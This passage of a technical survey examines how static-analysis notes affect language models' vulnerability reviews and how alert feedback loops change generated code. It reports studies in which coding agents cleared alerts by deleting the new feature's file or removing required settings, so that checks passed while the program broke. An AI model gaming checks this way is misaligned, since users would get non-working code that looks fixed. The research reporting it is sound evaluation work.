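int id = read_id(stream);
if (id > 255)
    return -1;
entry = &table[id];
```

A negative `id` passes the check and makes the program use memory in front of the table. The repair changes the condition to `id < 0 || id > 255`. The notes about the last line could then be:

| Version | True note | False note |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | nothing here ensures that `id` is at least 0 | false assurance: the function checks that `id` is at least 0 |
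| Repaired | `id` is between 0 and 255 | false alert: nothing here ensures that `id` is at least 0 |

In each of the experiment's six conditions, a model had to decide whether a function was vulnerable or safe. In four of them, it received no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations near the repair, or only true notes about other operations. In the other two, it received false assurances for some vulnerable functions or false alerts for some repaired functions.

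Any note about the table access, true or false, draws attention to that line. Liu and Gao therefore compared each false note with a true one about the same operation in the same function. Any consistent difference in the verdicts then comes from the note's content rather than from the attention it attracts.

Altogether, the study used 916 pairs of functions and eleven model configurations, which made 16,572 reviews. The main comparisons used 187 of the pairs.

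True notes made little difference. Supplying all of them raised accuracy by 2 percentage points for both configurations tested, which could easily be chance. Notes about operations near the repair raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, which could also be chance. Liu and Gao used the repair to select these notes, which gave the model more help than a real analyser could.

False notes had different effects depending on what they claimed. In the table, a function is cleared when the model judges it safe.

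| Configuration | Vulnerable functions found, true notes | Vulnerable functions found, false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Repaired functions cleared, false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

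With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with them. True notes had raised its detection by about 6 points over no notes, so some of this drop may come from losing a true note rather than from believing a false one. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is less certain because it is based on only 29 functions.

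False alerts never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised it for two configurations. When a note reported a missing check, the models typically looked at the line, found the check and cleared the function. An assurance, however, seemed to give them a reason to stop looking. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alerts but only 28% of the false assurances.

When asked specifically to verify the claims in separate calls, the same model, deepseek-chat, refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alerts. The difference during reviews therefore seems to come mostly from whether the model verifies a claim. False assurances may also be harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is missing, whereas refuting a false alert only requires finding one.

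A reviewer that is suspicious of alerts can also reject true ones. In those separate calls, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true notes about missing checks, but only 2% of the true notes about existing checks.

### The replication on seven more models

Accuracy alone can hide a model's deference to the notes. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will find most of the vulnerable ones whatever the notes claim. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

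assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alert shift = P(vulnerable | false alert) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alert shift

They calculated the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alert shift on repaired ones. A positive asymmetry means false assurances influenced the model more than false alerts did.

Liu and Gao developed this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, but fixed their hypothesis and analysis before testing seven new models. On average, false assurances moved the new models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alerts moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The asymmetry averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models.

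False assurances significantly lowered detection for four of the seven models, by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7 Max. Kimi K2.6 was the exception to the asymmetry. It labelled most functions vulnerable, and neither kind of false note had much effect on it.

All eleven configurations used models from four Chinese companies, and nine ran without a reasoning mode. The models saw one function at a time. An agent that can search a repository, or a model that reasons for longer, might check assurances more often.

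### Why correct notes add little

A preliminary experiment may explain why true notes had little effect. Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to work out the output of 135 short Python programs step by step, then checked the statements in its reasoning. None of its 337 statements about the programs' structure was wrong, so an analyser that supplied facts about structure would have had nothing to correct. About ten of its 920 statements about what happened in a particular run were wrong, including some that miscounted lengths or loop repetitions.

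They then gave the same model 30 pairs of C and C++ functions. It judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. Presenting the notes as a checklist lowered this to five or six pairs, because the model called more functions safe after working through it. Its statements about individual lines were almost always correct. Its mistakes were overlooking problems or misjudging their importance, and in several cases it abandoned a correct judgement because of a note.

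This explanation applies only to facts that the model can read in the code it has. The analyser and the model both examined one function at a time. A taint path through three other files would give such a model new information, and might save an agent a long search. Liu and Gao did not test notes of that kind.

Style alerts also tell the model which rules a team has chosen to follow, which it can't learn from the code alone. This may partly explain why alerts in the prompt helped CodeLlama more than true notes helped the vulnerability reviewers. CodeLlama was also a much weaker model, so it had more to gain from help.

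### Checking each claim in a separate call

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes to make models more careful. On the first set of functions, rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On a new set, the gain was only about 8 points and could have been chance. They had picked this wording because it did best on the first set, which probably exaggerated the initial gain.

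The models still accepted false assurances when each note included the source line it cited, even though that line contradicted the assurance.

A separate checking step worked better:

1. In the first call, the model checks every claim against the code, quotes the line that decides it, and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
2. A program sorts the claims by these marks.
3. In the second call, the model reviews the function. It sees the confirmed and unclear claims, followed by the refuted ones under a heading that tells it not to rely on them.

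Liu and Gao tested this method once, on 300 unused pairs. When the notes contained false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. Detection by qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances but fell by 5 points with true notes. Both changes for qwen-plus could be due to chance, so the method has good support only for deepseek-chat.

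The refuted claims are worth showing. In earlier tests on a separate development set, listing them in the notes as refuted gave a gain of 13 points, compared with 6 points for removing them. The checking step doubles the number of calls, although its answers are short.

In another method, the model gave a verdict before seeing any notes and could then revise it after reading them. On the development set, this was the only method in which true notes clearly helped, with a gain of 5 points. It protected less well against false assurances than the separate check did, and Liu and Gao did not include it in the final test.

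### Deference to other tools

Models also accept wrong results from tools other than static analysers. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of web searches, document summaries and calculations before passing them to 14 models. When the errors were less obvious, the models repeated 68.0% of the wrong search results and 35.5% of the wrong calculations. On questions the models had answered correctly without the tool, the rates were still 56.4% and 33.5%.

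Models sometimes repeated errors they had noticed. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in 96% of the runs in which it then gave the wrong calculation as its answer.

How a result reaches the model can also matter. Six of the models adopted 40% of the wrong calculations when they had called the tool themselves, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output. For searches and summaries, it made little difference who supplied the output. An agent that runs an analyser itself might therefore defer to it more than the models in Liu and Gao's experiment, which received the notes in their prompts.

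Instructions helped only partly, as they had with the analyser's notes. When told to verify conflicting results, the six models adopted wrong calculations 30% of the time, down from 40%.

A stronger model is not necessarily more sceptical. In a smaller test of searches, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the plausible errors. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a tool that predicts the category of a research paper. The agents' agreement with the tool rose from 60% to 98% as the models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

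A model's task may also affect how it treats an alert. Models reviewing code often checked false alerts and rejected them, but models writing code can be much more likely to comply. In a test by Lunghi and colleagues, an alert flagged a network setting that the specification required, and the models writing the code removed the setting in response in 79 of 83 cases.

### Whether an agent should start from a SAST report

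Codex Security starts its search from the repository rather than from a SAST tool's alerts. In March 2026, OpenAI gave three reasons for this design:

- **Narrowing:** a list of alerts shows where another tool has already looked. An agent that starts there may spend too much effort on the same parts of the program and miss other kinds of flaw.
- **Built-in assumptions:** alerts depend on assumptions about which checks work and which data to trust. If these are wrong, they can turn an open investigation into a choice between confirming and dismissing each alert.
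- **Measurement:** when a review starts from another tool's findings, it is hard to tell what the agent would have discovered by itself, and therefore hard to improve the agent.

OpenAI accepts that existing alerts can help with narrow, well-known classes of bug, and it recommends SAST tools as one of several layers of defence. But it objects to using their reports as the agent's starting point.

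An agent can use a report without trusting it or limiting its search to it. OpenAI's August 2026 tutorial, *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK*, shows how part of this could work. The review starts from Semgrep and Bandit alerts, which a managing agent distributes among specialist agents for injection, authentication and configuration. Another agent is then told to judge the code again and treat the scanners' labels and the specialists' conclusions as hypotheses. The program also records which rule raised each alert.

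In the demonstration, the agents examined ten possible problems in two deliberately vulnerable applications. They confirmed six, dismissed two and left two for further review. In one of the unresolved cases, the program decoded a login token without checking its signature. The program had already sent the token to another service for verification, but the agents could not see that service's code and so could not tell whether the token was safe to trust.

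The workflow addresses the concern about built-in assumptions, and its records help with measurement. But it examines only what the scanners flagged, so it does not address narrowing. The demonstration had no independent list of correct answers and did not compare the workflow with an agent that started from the code.

An agent could avoid much of the narrowing by reviewing the repository first and reading the alerts afterwards. This order would keep the benefit seen in VulnBench 2.0, where running the two tools separately and combining their findings caught more vulnerabilities than either tool alone. It also resembles the method in which deepseek-chat gave a verdict before seeing the notes.

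A direct test of the narrowing argument would run the same agent on the same repositories with and without a report, and count the vulnerabilities it found that were not in the report. OpenAI did not publish such a comparison alongside its argument. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates fell by more than 50%, but this figure describes the product's improvement over time.

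The experiments with notes provide only indirect evidence about narrowing. True notes about irrelevant operations did not lower accuracy, which counts against the argument, but the checklist made deepseek-chat label more functions safe, which supports it. The functions in the main tests were at most 150 lines long, so the models could read them in full. Narrowing is a greater risk in a large repository, where an agent has to choose which files to open.

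The argument about built-in assumptions has better support, although mainly for assurances. Models often accepted false assurances, while false alerts usually did little harm, and a SAST report consists mostly of alerts. But a model might also treat a missing alert as evidence that the code is safe. In the redirect example, an analyser that accepts the check raises no alert, even though the program decodes the address afterwards. Liu and Gao tested only explicit assurances, not missing alerts.

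A team can easily solve the measurement problem by running the agent without the report on some of the same code. The problem is still a good reason for OpenAI to keep the report from the agent while developing it, but it matters much less to a team that only wants to find as many vulnerabilities as possible.

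## Returning alerts to the model that wrote the code

In experiments, a feedback loop between an analyser and the model that wrote the code consistently removes most of the alerts. Few of these experiments also tested whether the revised programs worked and were secure. Lunghi and colleagues ran the most thorough of those that did, and found clear gains with only one of three models and on only one of three benchmarks.

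### The loop and its stopping rules

The basic loop fits in a short function:

```python
def feedback_loop(task, max_rounds):
    program = write(task)                         # the model
    for _ in range(max_rounds):
        alerts = check(program)                   # the analyser
        if not alerts:
            return program                        # nothing left to fix
        revised = repair(task, program, alerts)   # the model again
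        if revised == program:
            return program                        # no further change
        if acceptable(revised, program):
            program = revised
    return program                                # budget used up
```

The loop ends when the analyser raises no alerts, when the model returns the program unchanged, or when the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds. Most of the systems described below allow five to ten rounds. The same loop can check JSON records and Terraform files.

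The `acceptable` step is there because a revision can be worse than the program it replaces. At a minimum, it should reject code that does not parse, which would otherwise count as clean. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, use a stricter rule that combines alerts with tests. Each program S gets a score:

f(S) = −(total weight of its alerts), if S passes all its tests

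f(S) = −∞, if S fails any test

A high-severity security alert from Bandit has a weight of 30, a medium one 20 and a low one 10, while any alert from the linter Pylint has a weight of 3. The loop keeps a revision only if it scores at least as high as the current program. If both programs fail their tests, the one with the lower total alert weight scores higher.

*ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) prepares web projects for deployment. It allows three attempts per problem and five cycles in all. It accepts a fix only if the check that raised the alert now passes, and it reverses any fix that breaks another check. Most of its rules have a ready-made fix that needs no model, but the checks still rejected 25 of the 237 fixes reported as applied.

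In a coding agent, the harness can run the analyser automatically. *YUL* (2026) describes hooks, which are commands that a user attaches to fixed points in the agent's work, such as the end of each edit. A check attached this way runs every time, whether or not the model would have chosen to run it. A hook can also block an action, in which case the model receives the hook's message instead of the action's result and can try again.

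### From raw alerts to rollback

The simplest variant returns the alerts exactly as the analyser printed them. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) did this with CodeQL in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*. In one task, a web function deletes an image whose name comes from the visitor. The model received the type of weakness, its line and column, and a sentence about the danger of paths that users can influence. In a second version, GPT-4o first expanded the alert into an explanation and a suggested fix, such as restricting deletions to one directory.

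Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, introduced feedback-driven security patching (FDSP), which separates choosing a fix from making it:

1. Bandit checks the program and writes a report.
2. The model reads the report and proposes several different fixes.
3. The model revises the program according to one proposal, for up to a set number of rounds.
4. If Bandit still raises alerts, the model moves on to the next proposal.

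*PromSec* (2024) uses the analyser only to score the code and determine when to stop, and does not give the alerts to the language model. A neural network alters a graph of the program's structure to reduce the number of weaknesses, and another step turns the graph back into code. The language model then writes a prompt that could have produced this code and uses that prompt to generate the next version.

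All these methods wait until the program is complete and then rewrite it. Lunghi and colleagues propose two strategies, Comment and Steering, that interrupt the model while it is writing. Semgrep runs after each completed line, as long as the code so far parses. Suppose the model writes this line:

```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET
```

Semgrep raises an alert because a malicious file can attack Python's standard XML parser. The harness stops the model and deletes the flagged line.

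With Comment, the model is told to describe each block of code in a comment before writing it. The harness goes back to the last of these comments and adds another, which begins "I will avoid this issue" and includes the alert's message. With Steering, the harness leaves the remaining code alone and adds the alert and a recommended fix to the end of the prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for every rule in advance. With either method, the model might then import a safer parser from the `defusedxml` library and continue.

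If the same alert returns, Steering restarts the program from the beginning, because an earlier decision may have caused the problem. After five rollbacks, or when a round would repeat an earlier one, the model finishes the program with the analyser switched off.

Self-Refine, an older method, is a useful control because it has no analyser. The model criticises its own program and revises it until it finds nothing more to criticise. If a loop that returns alerts does no better than Self-Refine, the loop's gains may come from the extra revision rather than from the alerts.

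### Early results

The early experiments mostly measured success with analysers, often the same ones that had supplied the alerts. In *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2024) asked four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to write C functions for 100 small tasks. On 89 of the tasks, all four models produced code that compiled, which gave 356 programs. Depending on the model, 46% to 65% of these passed their tests. Infer, a static analyser from Meta that looks for memory errors, raised 44 alerts, five of them false positives, in 28 of the programs.

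The models were poor at finding these flaws themselves. Llama 3 8B found one of 25, while Gemma 7B found 23 but raised so many false positives that its precision never exceeded 4%. They were much better at repair. Given Infer's alerts and up to six rounds to fix the code, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral each removed 39 of the 44 alerts, Llama 3 8B removed 29, and Gemma removed 24.

Across the four models, 39 alerts remained after repair, and a manual check found that only one was about a real flaw. At most 20 of the other 38 could have been false from the start, because each model received only five false positives. So the models apparently fixed at least 18 flaws in ways that Infer did not recognise. A loop that stops only when there are no alerts would keep changing code whose flaws were already fixed.

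Dolcetti and colleagues do not report whether the programs still passed their tests after these security repairs. In a separate experiment, they returned failed tests instead of alerts, and Llama 3 70B repaired 92 of 155 incorrect programs (the paper's introduction gives 96).

Blyth and colleagues ran their loop with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks for up to ten rounds. The share of programs with a Bandit alert fell from about 45% to between 13% and 15%, depending on how many alerts went into each prompt. The share with naming, layout or documentation alerts fell from about 85% to 11% in the best configuration. Sending one alert at a time gave the worst results on most measures. Many programs stopped improving after three or four rounds, and 5% of rounds introduced a new security problem.

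The share of programs that passed their tests rose by about 10 percentage points, to 47%. Some of this gain probably came from the details of failed tests, which the prompts included along with the alerts. The reductions in alerts are also less impressive than they look, because the loop used Bandit and Pylint to choose which revisions to keep.

One of Blyth and colleagues' examples is a repair that removes an alert and breaks the program. The function counts the rows in a database table, and these are the relevant lines in shortened form:

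```python
# Before: Bandit reports a possible SQL injection
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")

# After: no alert
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

An SQL parameter can stand for a value but not a table name, so the database rejects the new query. The function then prints an error instead of returning a count, but Blyth and colleagues describe the injection as resolved. Their acceptance rule would catch this failure if the original program had passed its tests, but only about 37% did.

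In Alrashedy and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's first proposed fix for the same flaw was also to use parameters. Its second was to use a list of approved table names, with the explanation that parameters do not work for table names. This is a good reason to generate several proposals before choosing one.

Alrashedy and colleagues used Bandit to guide the repairs and both Bandit and CodeQL to measure them. The table gives their results for GPT-4 on the same 470 tasks.

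| Method | Programs flagged by Bandit | Programs flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Model looks for flaws and fixes them | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Model writes a critique, then revises | 24.8% | 8.7% |
| Raw Bandit alerts | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Bandit alerts with an explanation | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

Returning Bandit's alerts to the model works far better than having it criticise its own work when Bandit is also used to count the remaining flaws. The advantage almost disappears when they are counted with CodeQL, which was not used to give the model feedback. CodeQL misses flaws too, so this doesn't prove that the alerts were useless, but Bandit's figures clearly exaggerate their benefit. The experiment also did not test whether the programs worked.

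Yan and colleagues gave models coding tasks designed to provoke certain flaws. Feedback lowered GPT-4o's rate of those flaws by 7.3 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Alerts with explanations worked better than raw alerts on two of the three benchmarks, especially for models that follow instructions well. They had no consistent advantage on the third, which uses tasks from real projects. CodeQL both supplied the alerts and scored the repairs.

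### A test with independent oracles

An oracle is the test, exploit or judge that an experiment uses to decide whether code is really correct or secure. Lunghi and colleagues used oracles that were independent of the analysers guiding the model. They chose three Python benchmarks that differ in how well an analyser's alerts fit the tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Security oracle | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
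| SecEvalPlus | 140 short programs | security tests | rare |
| BaxBench | 84 web servers | attacks on the running server | the most common one contradicts the specification |
| RiskyPy | 73 short programs | a language model | common, because the benchmark's developers chose tasks that trigger them |

RiskyPy should therefore favour static analysis. Its oracle is the least certain of the three. Two experienced engineers labelled 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 33 (66%). The judging model agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, about as often as the engineers agreed with each other. Because the labels are this uncertain, differences of a few points on RiskyPy mean little.

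The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is much larger than the other two. Each strategy had at most five rounds. The main measure was the share of tasks for which the final program both worked and was secure. DeepSeek had the best results:

| Strategy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance (baseline) | 31.4% | 38.9% | 52.5% |
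| Self-Refine, no analyser | 31.2% | 37.7% | 63.5% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 31.2% | 2.4% | 66.2% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 30.2% | 24.6% | 61.6% |
| PromSec | 29.3% | 38.1% | 44.7% |
| Comment | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.7% |
| Steering | 34.8% | 28.6% | 64.4% |

On RiskyPy, the gains from Steering, FDSP with Bandit, and Self-Refine were statistically significant. Self-Refine, which uses no alerts, came within a point of Steering, so an analyser does not seem necessary for much of the improvement. Steering raised the share of secure programs from 54.3% to 77.6% but lowered the share of working programs from 96.3% to 82.2%.

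None of the gains on SecEvalPlus was significant, and no strategy beat DeepSeek's baseline on BaxBench. Neither Qwen model improved significantly on any benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B with Comment scored 0.5 to 3.2 points above its baseline on all three, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

On RiskyPy, Steering increased Qwen2.5-72B's share of secure programs from 42.0% to 56.6%. But it reduced the share that worked from 82.6% to 62.6%, and the share that were both secure and working fell from 34.7% to 30.6%. PromSec reduced the working share even more for the smaller Qwen model, to only 1.4% on RiskyPy. The published version of PromSec did not include a trained network, so Lunghi and colleagues trained their own, and the original might have done better.

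The results look much better when an analyser does the scoring. Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP were each tested with three models on RiskyPy, giving twelve comparisons. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all twelve, by 12 to 48 percentage points, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two. For DeepSeek with Steering, the share that worked and had no alerts rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, while the share that worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%.

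Lunghi and colleagues conclude that guidance helps only if the analyser can detect the flaw, the alert is compatible with the task, and the model can make the fix.

### Flaws that the analyser does not report

The model gets no feedback about a flaw that raises no alert. On SecEvalPlus, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs, so even if the model fixed every flagged program, more than 94% would remain insecure.

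The next table covers the working programs that DeepSeek wrote without guidance.

| Benchmark | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

An analyser that flagged programs at random would have a precision equal to the share of programs that are insecure. Measured precision on BaxBench was slightly below that share, so an alert provided no evidence that an attack would succeed. On RiskyPy, recall was high mainly because the analysers flagged nearly everything. About half of the flagged programs were secure, and the loop would still ask the model to change them.

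These figures apply to Semgrep and Bandit with general rules, most of which match patterns. Taint analysis with CodeQL might do better, but it is too slow to run after every line. It could still check a finished program, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

An alert can also disappear while the program stays insecure. On RiskyPy, this happened in 9% to 12% of cases where an alert interrupted Steering. The program may have had a second flaw that raised no alert, or the model may have removed the flagged pattern without fixing the vulnerability.

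### An alert that contradicts the task

BaxBench runs each web server in a container, an isolated environment with its own network. The specification requires the server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which means every network address the container has, so that programs outside the container can connect. Semgrep's rule flags this setting because on an ordinary computer it can expose a private server to the network. The alert typically leads a model to make this change:

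```python
# Required by the specification
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)

# After the alert
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)
```

The second address accepts connections only from inside the container. The server starts normally, but no user can reach it.

The application had worked without guidance in all 83 cases, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of them, even though Steering's prompt limited them to following recommendations that did not conflict with the task. Two of the three models never kept the setting.

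Some security figures improve as a result, because attackers cannot reach the server either. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attacks could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. FDSP with Bandit made the same change more often. No attack succeeded against the resulting applications, but only 2.4% of them worked.

Developers often ignore false positives, but a model in a feedback loop is more likely to change the code, and the damage may not appear until the server is in use. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the specification before they reach the model. For the network setting, a team could switch off one rule in projects that run in containers.

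The models did not act on every alert. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program receives while running, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues suggest letting a model fix the problem or justify the code from the specification, but have not tested this.

### Fixes that need restructuring

Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering. For each rule, Lunghi and colleagues counted how often the final program became secure and how often it stopped working. The table gives the share of cases solved minus the share broken, in percentage points.

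| Flagged code | Usual fix | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | import a safer parser | −6 | +3 | +28 |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | write code that handles only the allowed input | −32 | −33 | +64 |
| `pickle`, which can run code while loading data | use another data format | −50 | −21 | +42 |
| Program started through a shell | pass the arguments as a list | −28 | −4 | −2 |
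| Server listening on every address | none, if the task requires it | −26 | −16 | −23 |

Replacing the XML parser usually means changing one import, but replacing `eval` is harder. A calculator program can use `eval` to work out `3 * (4 + 5)` in one line. Without it, the program needs its own code to handle brackets and the order of operations. The Qwen models often removed `eval` but failed to build a working replacement.

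Model size alone does not explain the difference. Qwen2.5-72B has five times as many parameters as the 14-billion-parameter model, but it solved only 6.5% of its cases on RiskyPy Steering, compared with 1.5% for the smaller model and 25.0% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek is also newer and from a different company, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered. Some counts are small, with 6 to 14 `pickle` cases per model.

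The table probably understates the harm, because Lunghi and colleagues classified a case as unaffected if the original program was already secure, even when Steering broke that program. Over three runs of BaxBench alone, about 45 fewer of DeepSeek's applications worked with Steering than without it, but the classification lists only 32 broken cases for DeepSeek across all three benchmarks.

A team using a model like Qwen would be safest returning only alerts that have a simple, local fix. The team should also test each rule before returning alerts from it, because even the XML rule helped only one of the two Qwen models, and only slightly.

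### Tokens and running time

Comment and Steering rewrite only part of a program, so they use far fewer tokens than the other strategies, but they don't always save time. The table gives each strategy's resource use on RiskyPy as a multiple of the baseline.

| Strategy | DeepSeek: output tokens | DeepSeek: time | Qwen2.5-72B: output tokens | Qwen2.5-72B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
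| Steering | 1.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 8.5 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 9.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Self-Refine | 18.3 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| PromSec | 24.1 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.2 |

DeepSeek's baseline took about 2 seconds and 445 tokens per program. Steering raised this to about 19 seconds and 760 tokens, and FDSP with Bandit raised it to about 16 seconds and 4,400 tokens. Steering was slower because Semgrep ran after every line and each rollback required a new request to the provider. The same delays added relatively little for Qwen2.5-72B, which already took about 20 seconds per program without guidance.

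Checking after each function instead of each line might reduce the delay, but the model would then have more code to rewrite after an alert. The measured times also depended on how busy the servers were, so the token counts are more reliable. They also matter when choosing a method, because a team could use the same number of tokens to generate several programs and keep the best one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compares this alternative with feedback loops.

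### Coding agents that delete the feature

Lunghi and colleagues tested models without the tools of a coding agent. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested Claude Code with three recent models on proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Each change added a small feature, and 25 of the changes contained a total of 31 deliberate defects. Many defects broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on one part of the program using another. The agents worked either alone or with alerts from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The alerts gave the location of each defect and the goal of the repair.

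Every model worked on each change five times, which made 125 runs per set-up. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the new feature.

| Model | Alone | With alerts, no deletion check | With alerts and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% repaired, 13 features removed | 54% repaired, 19 removed | 69% repaired, 7 removed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% repaired, 31 removed | 70% repaired, 29 removed | 90% repaired, 2 removed |
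| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% repaired, 44 removed | 85% repaired, 17 removed | 93% repaired, 0 removed |

The agents often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. With the deletion check on, the checker also raised an alert when such a file was deleted, and the agents then usually repaired the code instead. The check covers only whole files. In 21 Python repairs across the study, the agent kept the file but removed the behaviour that the change had added.

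These gains are much larger than those in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, probably because all three of their conditions held. The checker detected all 31 defects, the alerts matched rules that the projects wanted to enforce, and the models were strong. Nine free analysers with their standard rules detected only 8 of the 31. Wynter's company makes the checker, so the study is a favourable case. The study also didn't run the projects' tests. The agents had no compiler, which probably caused some of the failed repairs in Rust and C++.

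Good alerts reduced the need for an expensive model. Sonnet with alerts repaired twice as many runs as Fable without them, and cost $0.17 per change compared with $0.91 for Fable.

The alerts could also make an agent's own review less thorough. One change added a required argument to a function but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the alerts, it repaired the whole defect every time. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the argument a default value, which made all four calls valid. Wynter recommends instructing agents to look for related problems beyond the alerts. The checker now reports all four calls.

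## Whether the gains survive equal cost and independent tests

An analyser-guided method can look better than it is because it often uses several times as much computing as its single-attempt baseline, and because researchers often score it with the same analyser that guided it. In October 2026, Kadam compared such methods at equal computing budgets and with independent measures. A feedback loop still removed far more alerts than a baseline with the same computing budget, but it did not clearly produce more programs that both worked and were secure.

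Extra attempts improve results even without feedback, just as repeated reviews find more flaws. A feedback loop that calls the model four times should therefore have to outperform the best of four independent attempts, as chosen by a sensible selection method.

The scoring problem is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 50 both work and are secure. The analyser raises alerts on 40 of the 100, and a feedback loop clears the alerts on 30 of those:

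| What happened when the alerts disappeared | Programs | Change in working, secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| The model fixed a real flaw and the program still works | 6 | +6 |
| The model removed the flaw along with a required feature | 8 | 0 |
| The flaw remains in a form the analyser does not recognise | 6 | 0 |
| The alert was false and the revision did no harm | 4 | 0 |
| The alert was false and the revision broke a good program | 6 | −6 |

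The number of programs with alerts falls from 40 to 10, while the number that both work and are secure stays at 50. Lunghi and colleagues' RiskyPy results were similar, with large gains in alert-free programs and much smaller gains in secure ones.

### What 628 studies measured

Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, on making generated code more secure, more maintainable or faster. Claude models screened the papers and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed their decisions. The studies contained 737 evaluations, each of one technique in one study, and 76% reported an improvement in the intended quality. For nearly 30% of these improvements, the study did not report the effect on correctness, and for about another 25%, correctness was unchanged, mixed or worse.

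Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve. A study of a security method would therefore rarely show that the code had become harder to maintain. Feedback loops kept programs correct mainly when they tested each revision before accepting it.

These counts are approximate, because a second person who checked a sample disagreed with about 21% of the recorded directions of effect. At that error rate, the share of evaluations that showed an improvement could be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

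### Using the analyser to choose a program

Best-of-n sampling means generating n candidates and keeping the one that a ranking rule scores highest. Kadam built the ranking rule from analysers:

1. The model writes n programs for the same task, without seeing any alerts.
2. The harness runs the example tests included in the task and filters out programs that fail.
3. Pylint, Bandit and Safety check the remaining programs. Safety looks for dependencies with known vulnerabilities.
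4. The harness keeps the program whose alerts have the lowest total weight.

This resembles the score that Blyth and colleagues used to accept or reject revisions, but here it ranks separate attempts. The model never receives an alert, so it can't damage a program by acting on a false one. The ranking can still place a bad program high if the example tests miss the fault, and it can't fix a flaw that all n programs share.

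Best-of-n is simpler than a loop and can generate all its programs in parallel. Each attempt needs only the task as input, while each repair also needs the current program and its alerts. But a loop can stop once the alerts are gone. Kadam's iterative methods used about 60% of their allowed calls, so best-of-n did not necessarily use less compute in the experiment.

### The comparison at four calls

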